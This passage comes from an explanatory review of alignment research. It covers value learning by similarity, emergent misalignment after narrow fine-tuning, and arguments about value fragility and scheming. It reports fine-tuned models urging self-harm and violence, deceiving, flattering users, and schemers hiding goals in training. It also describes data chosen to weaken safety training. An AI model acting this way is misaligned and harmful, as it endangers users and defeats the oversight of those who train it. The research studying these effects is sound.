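The tables came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two actions depended on the distance between their lists. The other four were OpenAI chat models, which rated each pair directly. GPT-4's ratings correlated best with people's, at 0.40, followed by GPT-4o's at 0.36. Two small multilingual embedding models came next at about 0.31, then a later version of GPT-4 at 0.30. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.15, less than most of the embedding models, and the two lowest scores were 0.06. The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap between the chat models and people. The models were asked how "related" two actions were,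 but people rated how similar they were, and paying and refusing to pay are closely related but not morally similar.

### Rewards and harmful choices

As a control, Wynn and colleagues compared the human similarity table with one based only on the length of each description. They also defined a trivial "value" based on length.

| Similarities | Value to learn | Mean score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Mean score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
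|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human | Fairness | 94.4 | 15 | 85.4 | 3 |
| Length | Fairness | 45.7 | 530 | 51.1 | 430 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The human similarities helped a lot with learning about morality and fairness. They were worse than the length-based similarities for learning about length, as one would expect, though neither helped much with the length of new descriptions.

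Using a bad similarity table can be worse than using none. With 25 actions and 1,000 steps, a learner could try each action about 40 times, which is plenty for learning 25 separate scores, yet the length-based learner still made bad choices more than half the time. In simulations with invented morality scores, Wynn and colleagues likewise found that below a certain level of alignment, learners did worse than a version of Thompson sampling that ignored similarity.

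Results for the 20 language models were less dramatic. On new actions, the correlation between a model's representational alignment and the learner's mean score was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.35 for fairness. It was positive for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on a person's own abilities for people to share one notion of it. The results also supported the prediction about old and new actions. For the nine values other than difficulty, the score on new actions had correlations of 0.50 to 0.77 with alignment on pairs of one old and one new action, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 with alignment on pairs of old actions.

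The effect during learning was weaker, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.36. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners picked more actions that scored just under 50 and far fewer that scored near 0. This is a reasonable defence, since the cut-off treats a score of 49 like a score of 2, but it means the claim of safer learning depends on how one counts harm.

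The paper reports almost all of these correlations as significant at p < 0.0001, including some as low as 0.13. Twenty models are too few to give such low p-values for these correlations, so the calculation must treat repeated runs with the same model as separate data points. A correlation of 0.63 among 20 models would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but one of 0.13 could easily do so.

Models with more human-like similarities may also differ in other ways, so comparing models can't show that the similarities caused the better results. In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues moved each model's table step by step towards the human one, and every learner improved. This is good evidence that more human-like similarities cause better results in learners of this type, which are designed to generalise by similarity.

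### From kernel learners to language models

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models choose actions directly, with the earlier rewards listed in the prompt. Representational alignment correlated only 0.10 with reward. The models made almost no immoral choices (fewer than three on average even for the worst), so better similarity judgements had little room to help. The models had evidently learned most of the relevant judgements beforehand. A harder test would need cases where a model can't already predict what people would say.

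*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) gives more direct evidence that similarity affects what language models learn about values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how the models' adherence to 66 values changed. For each value, they compared the models' internal activity when responses supported it with the activity when responses opposed it. The more alike two values were on this measure, the more training on one tended to increase adherence to the other, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation was only 0.05 when similarity was measured between written descriptions of the values. A developer therefore can't tell from the names of two values whether a model will generalise from one to the other.

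The original experiment also has narrower limits. Its fifty actions come from one category, so they cover very little of human conduct, and several are odd, such as demanding a live chicken from a customer. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Averaging their answers removed disagreement, so the experiment can't show whether similarities that suit the average person would help a learner serve someone with unusual values.

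### Whether larger models see more human-like similarities

If human-like similarity judgements help models learn values, it matters whether models acquire them just by getting bigger. The largest comparison is by Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, 35,000 times per model, and compared the resulting maps of 128 objects with a map based on millions of human judgements. Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and match. But size was not a significant predictor once the analysis included other properties of the models. The best predictor was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions.

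This doesn't quite show that size is irrelevant, because the width of a model's layers, another of the properties, did predict a better match, and bigger models usually have wider layers. Still, open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, so greater capability doesn't guarantee more human-like similarities.

Human-like similarity judgements may also be easier to achieve for objects than for emotions, abstract concepts or figurative language. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions of meaning. The larger models were closer to people on eight dimensions but showed no significant improvement on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive), both of which matter for moral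 judgement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports worse results for abstract concepts. The best of 21 models had a correlation of about 0.37 with people, compared with 0.92 among people, and larger models were not reliably closer. For figurative language, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, found little effect of size across three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion weights.

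Larger models often predict brain activity better, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work in which this advantage shrank or reversed after researchers controlled for the number of dimensions in a model's representations. Extra dimensions can improve the statistical fit to brain data whether or not they are human-like.

The findings on moral concepts seem to conflict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal representations separate moral concepts much as people do. But *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Centaur, largely rated a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners as no less moral than one to free *wrongfully* convicted prisoners. People saw a large difference. The two sentences are worded almost identically, so a learner that generalises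 by wording would make this sort of error.

Both findings could be true if models get the broad relations between moral concepts right but some close distinctions wrong. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found such a pattern when comparing language models with each other. The correlation between two models' similarity tables was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over pairs of very near neighbours. Part of the drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to fall when the items differ less. But the overall correlation that Wynn and colleagues use could hide the same weakness, which would matter because a learner relies most on the nearest neighbours of a new case.

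### Concept alignment

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for a stronger conclusion, that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before they can even try to align values. An earlier paper makes this claim precise.

In the main example of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way into the bakery's closed courtyard is through a building that Alice doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person sees the situation as it is, whereas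 their method infers a construal along with the reward.

They tested both methods on mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't notice. In the hardest case, the walker could reach the preferred goal without a shortcut in only one of three mazes, and went to the other goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. The joint method got it right, because a walker who preferred the other goal would have had no reason to go to the preferred goal in that one maze. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got the hardest case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other cases.

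Adding construals to the model could have made the walker's preferences harder to identify, as adding biases does. It worked here because the method considered only two construals and the data included a maze in which the choice between them made no difference. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features, and that a hard-coded list of construals would not be enough.

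The example also supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. The observer needs to know what Alice's mistaken picture of the city is, but it doesn't need to share it and should keep its own more accurate one. The kernel experiment shows that human-like similarities make learning faster and improve guesses about new cases, but not that learning is impossible without them. Wynn and colleagues themselves call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

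*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends the stronger view, arguing that nobody can compare or contest a value judgement about a situation they can't represent. It accepts that ordinary preference training works where people and models already represent situations compatibly. That may cover much of what people ask of language models, but probably not the unusual cases.

*Alignment Games* (2026) proposes helping people and AI systems notice and repair mismatched concepts as they work together. If someone asks for a fair division of chores, for instance, the system could find out whether "fair" means equal time or equal effort. The person and the system then need only enough shared understanding for the task, and the system can adopt this person's notion of fairness even if most people would mean something else.

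## Why narrow fine-tuning can change a model's conduct broadly

A learner that generalises by similarity can generalise bad behaviour as easily as good behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

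The flawed code is consistent with both a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well and a model that behaves badly everywhere. The examples don't determine which model training will produce, so the outcome depends on inductive bias. Here the bias affects how a model acts as well as what it can predict.

### Insecure code and its controls

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues used two controls. One model trained on secure answers, and another trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control shows that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause broad misalignment. It seems to matter whether the answer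 would harm an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and good advice caused none. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a grader gave higher scores to worse answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the breadth of the effect probably doesn't come from hidden details in the examples.

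The size of the effect varies a lot. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on several datasets. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from a single run. The last two rows show attempts to prevent the broad effect.

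| Training | Code: general | Code: in domain | Legal: general | Legal: in domain | Security: general | Security: in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Good answers | 1.3 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bad answers | 4.0 | 51.6 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 16.8 |
| Bad answers, with a penalty for drift | 0.4 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Bad answers, with 5% selected harmless data | 0.3 | 52.8 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

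### A narrow solution and a general one

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why training arrives at the general solution. To get a narrow solution for comparison, they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty suppressed the broad effect. They found that the general solution was more efficient, meaning it had a lower training loss for a given size of weight change, and more stable, meaning it better withstood disturbances to its weights. Kaczér and colleagues report that training the narrow solution a little further without the penalty made the misalignment broad again.

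A toy model shows how the smaller change can be the broader one. Suppose that fine-tuning adjusts two numbers. One, g, strengthens a general tendency to give bad advice, and the other, m, affects only medical advice. Medical conduct shifts by 3g + m, and conduct elsewhere shifts by 3g. The training data require

3g + m = 1

and contain nothing about other subjects. The narrow solution is g = 0 and m = 1. But gradient descent from zero ends at g = 0.3 and m = 0.1, because each step changes g three times as much as m. Conduct elsewhere then shifts by 0.9, almost as much as medical conduct. The total weight change is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32, compared with 1 for the narrow solution.

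The general solution is also more stable in this example. If we disturb each solution by a tenth of its own size in the worst direction, medical conduct misses its target by 0.32 for the narrow solution and 0.1 for the general one. The example also has a counterpart to the relapse. If we start from the narrow solution, drop the penalty, and raise the target medical shift from 1 to 1.2, gradient descent adds 0.06 to g and 0.02 to m. Conduct elsewhere then shifts by 0.18, nearly as much as the extra 0.2 in medical conduct.

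Both solutions fit the data, so efficiency and stability are measures of inductive bias. Gradient descent starts from the existing weights and takes a limited number of small steps, so it tends to end at a nearby solution. Its steps are also noisy, so it is less likely to settle on a solution that small disturbances would ruin. Neither tendency depends on which solution the developers wanted.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a related result from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, a group of similar weight settings has a cost of roughly

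nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. The group with the lowest cost is the most probable. Settings that tolerate disturbance well have a low λ. Suppose a simple solution has a λ lower by 10 than a more accurate one, but loses an extra 0.001 per example. With 6,000 examples the extra loss costs 6, while the lower complexity saves 87. The accurate solution becomes more probable only above about 117,000 examples. Training could therefore favour a simple, misaligned solution even when the intended one fits the data better. However, the theorem is about Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently.

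Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model both fitted the training data better and behaved better elsewhere. The largest advantage in behavior they found was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful topics. It was about 17 points on the 24 questions from the original research, but they attribute this to the small number of questions.

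All of these runs may have ended at essentially the same solution, so the search doesn't rule out others. The last row of Kaczér and colleagues' table suggests that others exist. The researchers chose harmless conversations that misaligned models predicted poorly and added them to the training data, increasing its size by 5%. General misalignment nearly disappeared, while in-domain misalignment remained. The architecture can therefore represent something close to the narrow solution, and training can reach it with a little more data.

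The KL penalty was less selective. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples, so it also discouraged the model from learning the narrow task. In a harmless test with redefined arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0%.

Low scores on general questions may also hide some of the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after some interventions, models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a certain kind of context.

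### Why the model has a general direction at all

In the toy model, the general tendency had a coefficient of 3 and the medical one a coefficient of 1. If we swap them, gradient descent ends close to the narrow solution. Comparisons of efficiency and stability take such features of the model as given. They explain why training uses a general direction that is already easy to reach, but not why the model has one.

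Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, may affect how a model generalises after fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses networks simple enough to solve mathematically and finds that the inductive bias of fine-tuning depends on what the network learned in pretraining. It can also depend on the relative scale of the starting weights, even when that scale doesn't affect the bias of pretraining itself. Two models could therefore learn the same thing in pretraining and still generalise differently after fine-tuning.

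Wang and colleagues propose that models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the test questions revealed no misalignment.

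Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In the most striking case, amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination.

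But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer form or the model's phrasing must matter. Zhang and colleagues caused broad misalignment with chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site, which suggests that the form matters more than the phrasing. The lowest-rated answers had a larger effect than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may simply be that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

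Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients, or the weight changes that training examples would cause, of individual code examples and harmful answers in a misaligned version of Mistral Small. In 86.5% of random pairs of one insecure and one secure code example, the insecure one was closer to the harmful answers. For a Qwen model the figure was only 60%, where 50% is chance. Both models were already misaligned, so the results don't show that this similarity existed before fine-tuning.

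### One direction or several

In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured the directions' similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means unrelated. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

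The format of the data may explain the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in every case, by about half on average. If different formats lead to different general solutions, a comparison of efficiency on one dataset may not hold for another.

They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. For 822 real user prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. The smaller this distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the correlation from the best-performing layer, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker.

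Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on individual questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A simple statistical model based on this activity explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores. The method worked even with activity from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions. So the model's earlier representations partly determine which questions will get misaligned answers. The fine-tuning data also matters, because the same model goes wrong on different questions after training on different data.

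Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models. The uneven spread of misalignment across questions is good evidence against a switch that affects all questions equally, but it doesn't rule out a persona that fine-tuning strengthens more in some contexts than in others.

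### How robust the effect is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again, so the apparent lasting recovery depended on a superficial difference between the datasets.

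Rao and colleagues called the effect brittle and didn't find the sudden internal change that earlier work had linked to its onset. However, they reproduced emergent misalignment, and they studied only one model, mostly with one dataset. Their result counts more against claims about how easily a model recovers than against the original finding. Li and colleagues found another kind of brittleness, in which adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harm score by more than 50 points out of 100.

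Another problem is that most studies report a single rate of misalignment, often from only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test items from each training domain. They measured each change as

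(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the rates of the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. An increase from 50% to 70%, for example, counts as 0.4, because it uses up 40% of the room for getting worse. Control models that trained on good answers to the same prompts changed very little.

Scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but were a poor guide to its kind. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet the fine-tuning increased discrimination by 0.18. Calling a solution "general" may therefore hide several different patterns of conduct.

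Models also differed greatly in susceptibility. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for the recent Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it unchanged, so the model may be resistant to this method rather than to emergent misalignment in general.

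### Whether good conduct spreads in the same way

The best evidence that good conduct also spreads comes from Wang and colleagues. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. After 35 steps with four examples each, training on secure code had reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced them to 0.5%.

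This shows that narrow training can restore good conduct, which is easier than creating it. GPT-4o already behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, and a few examples may have been enough to bring that behaviour back. The recovery was also incomplete, since the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Differences in answer length could also have contributed, given what Rao and colleagues found.

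More direct evidence comes from the study by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, in which training a model on one value tended to strengthen others that the model represented similarly. Good conduct did spread, but it spread between similar values and didn't move the model towards goodness in general.

Harmless training data can also make conduct worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on harmless human-written data. The model already sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users, and this became more common after the fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attempts to get harmful responses then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were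 lists or maths questions, which a person checking the data for bad content would have had no reason to remove.

The usual tests also leave little room to detect an improvement. Even without safety training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. None of these experiments trained a model on the reasons for good conduct. Training on reasons might affect conduct more broadly than training on examples alone, because reasons make explicit what the examples have in common. A better test would start with a model that behaves badly on many subjects for some cause other than narrow fine-tuning. Researchers could train it on good conduct in one subject, with and without reasons, and measure how its conduct changes in the others.

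## Whether a model that understands human values will act on them

A model that tells users to electrocute themselves after being trained on insecure code probably still knows that people object to this. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have argued for years about how likely a model is to know what people value without acting on it. They disagree partly about how much information human values contain, and partly about which of the many goals that fit its training data a model will learn.

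### Complex values and fragile values

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user tells the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds that the building must not explode, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After each correction, the device can still grant the wish in ways the user would hate. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

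In the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that the shortest program that reproduces a person's judgements is finite but argues that it is long, because people value many things that don't reduce to a single one such as happiness. This claim about description length is known as the complexity of value. The fragility of value is a separate claim, that a description with one part missing may lose nearly everything people care about. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so replays one ideal experience forever.

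Neither claim implies that values are hard to learn. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, states the thesis about an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans". That condition excludes the data a learner would use, and a target isn't infeasible to learn just because its description is long.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has questioned the fragility claim by comparing values to faces. Someone who describes a face by hand may forget to mention nostrils. A network trained on photographs also makes mistakes, but its output usually looks like a face. Learned values might likewise be slightly wrong in many places instead of lacking a whole component. Grace adds that small errors would be disastrous mainly if an AI took over suddenly and kept its values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend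 on whether people could correct the errors faster than the harm grew.

The comparison with faces depends on how a system uses what it has learned. A face generator produces typical faces, but a system that searches for the best plan will consider very unusual plans. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is terrible but gets the top score from a learned judge. A system that carries out a typical plan will rarely pick one of these. A system that scores a million plans and picks the highest will find about 100 of them, and may well choose one unless many good plans score equally high. Maximising a judge's score can therefore be dangerous even if the judge is right about 99.99% of plans.

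### What GPT-4's moral judgement changed

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, that language models had already overcome one of the expected difficulties of alignment. He separated getting an AI to care about human values from "value identification", which means producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person can. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe a situation to it and get a sensible written judgment. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about these judgments, but he thought that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard and should now consider alignment somewhat easier.

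The usual reply is that the worry was always about whether an AI would have human values. In a preface added to the wishes essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about what a superintelligence would need to want, not what it could predict or understand. The essay's text supports this reading. The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English, and Yudkowsky writes that a safe genie must share the user's values.

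Other texts fit Barnett's reading better. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. His objection concerns a function that has learned the wrong concept, and GPT-4 could already tell a happy person from a drawing of one. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by Soares, and asked why MIRI had stressed the complexity of value so much if it never expected identification to be hard.

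One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had long considered identifying human values much the easier part of the problem. Another pointed out that the examples of fragility involve extreme futures, and that GPT-4's good judgement in everyday cases is little evidence about those. Barnett answered that hardly any human could design a utopia either, and that under common-sense morality an AI should not do anything drastic and irreversible before people had worked out what they wanted.

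The texts therefore support the reply as an account of what Yudkowsky saw as the main difficulty, but not the stronger claim that MIRI never treated specifying values as difficult. Barnett's conclusion seems right within its limits. Developers now have a judge they can consult about ordinary cases, which they didn't have when Yudkowsky wrote about wishes.

### How few bits it takes to point at values

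In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth described how ordinary training might produce an aligned system, a possibility known as alignment by default. In the first of two stages, the system learns to predict the world.

A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything the person did, but we couldn't pick out any one part of it as the person's values. Real predictors can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The concept "tree" leaves out the pattern of the bark and the exact positions of the molecules, which make no predictable difference at a distance. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees, although nobody programmed the concept in. Wentworth thought it about 70% likely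 that a broad class of systems trained to predict would develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

This would help because it shortens the description the learner has to find. Suppose that a model represents a million concepts, and one of them is what people value. Picking it out takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. By the finite-class bound, a learner that only has to choose among these concepts needs at most 169 examples for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. Describing values from scratch might take billions of bits, but pointing to them would still take only about 20 once the model has learned these concepts.

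However, pointers to the wrong concepts are just as short. The model may also have a concept of what human raters approve of, and another of what sounds caring. This matters in Wentworth's second stage, when developers train the model on human feedback, which is always a proxy for what people value. The feedback has to be accurate enough that the model uses its concept of human values rather than an unrelated one, but noisy enough that the model doesn't learn to predict the raters instead.

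Suppose the raters' labels conflict with what people value in 5% of cases, and the learner chooses the shortest explanation of the labels. It can explain them by human values and list the exceptions, which takes about 0.29 bits per label. Or it can learn what causes the raters' mistakes, which might take 1,000 bits once but leaves no exceptions to list. A few dozen labels are enough to distinguish human values from unrelated concepts. After about 3,500 labels, the explanation that includes the causes of the raters' mistakes becomes the shorter one, and more data of the same kind strengthens the learner's preference for it.

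If the mistakes are random, the model cannot learn to predict them, and the upper limit disappears. But if the model already has a good concept of what raters approve of, the 1,000 bits may shrink to almost nothing, and there may be no number of labels at which it settles on values. This is a serious possibility, because language models are trained on a lot of text about how people evaluate each other's work. Wentworth acknowledged that the window might not exist, and gave the second stage a 10–20% chance even if the first succeeded, which makes about 10% overall.

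The right concept must also control what the system does. A commenter on Barnett's argument imagined a model's understanding of values as 4,000 unlabelled nodes among a trillion, with no "hook" connecting them to its motivation. Barnett replied that we can ask the model in words. This gives us the model's verdicts, but they guide its actions only if training or another part of the system makes them do so. If developers had a second system maximise the model's approval, that system could find nonsense that the model approves of. Developers also cannot identify which concept a system is pursuing just by watching it, because behaviour alone leaves a machine's goals about as ambiguous as a person's.

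### Counting goals

Many different goals could lead a system to behave well in training. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of a pessimistic argument from this fact: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a superintelligent system will probably have some other goal.

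Joe Carlsmith has applied this reasoning to scheming, in which a system behaves well in training to help it pursue a hidden goal later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific one. Carlsmith is more convinced by a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it.

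In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same argument would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. Almost all of these functions are useless on other problems, but the trained network generalised to those problems.

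Networks can represent the useless functions, so limited expressivity doesn't explain this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data while doing badly on other data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope argue that the count goes wrong because it treats all functions as equally likely. Training has an inductive bias, and we can't infer which functions it favours from how many there are.

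Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. They think a trained system has learned many habits that depend on context, and that describing it as having a goal is a way of summarising its behaviour. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies and also at small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies. Fodor thought natural selection could not determine which of the two the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about which it is, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. But an AI system may later face situations where two such targets differ, as when a black dot isn't a fly, and then it matters which one it pursues. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

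They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The comparison with overfitting doesn't justify such a low figure. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on held-out examples, so its developers will notice. A capable schemer would do well on those examples too, because doing well serves its hidden goal. The success of deep learning is strong evidence that training doesn't pick functions uniformly at random, but much weaker evidence about which of two functions it will pick when both give the same results on every test.

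### Counting weight settings

In defense of the counting argument, Evan Hubinger responds that we should instead count settings of a network's weights, and that simpler functions have more of them. If the weights take up N bits and a function depends on only k of those bits, the others can have any value, so 2^(N−k) settings produce the function. With 20 bits, a function that needs 5 has 32,768 settings, while a function that needs 17 has only 8. A random setting is more likely to produce the simple function than to produce one of 1,000 complicated functions, which have 8,000 settings between them. But 10,000 complicated functions would have 80,000 settings, more than the simple function has. The number of wrong goals therefore still matters, but each extra bit that a goal needs halves the number of settings that produce it.

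The two ways of counting can give different results even in a network with three weights. Suppose each input lists which of three features are present, and the network answers yes if the weights of those features add up to more than zero. In the training examples, the answer is no for every input with exactly two features and for the input with only the third feature. The network can represent only three functions that fit these examples.

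| Function | Weights that produce it | Share of functions | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yes | All three negative | 1/3 | 60% |
| Yes only when the first feature occurs alone | First positive but smallest in size, others negative | 1/3 | 20% |
| Yes only when the second feature occurs alone | Second positive but smallest in size, others negative | 1/3 | 20% |

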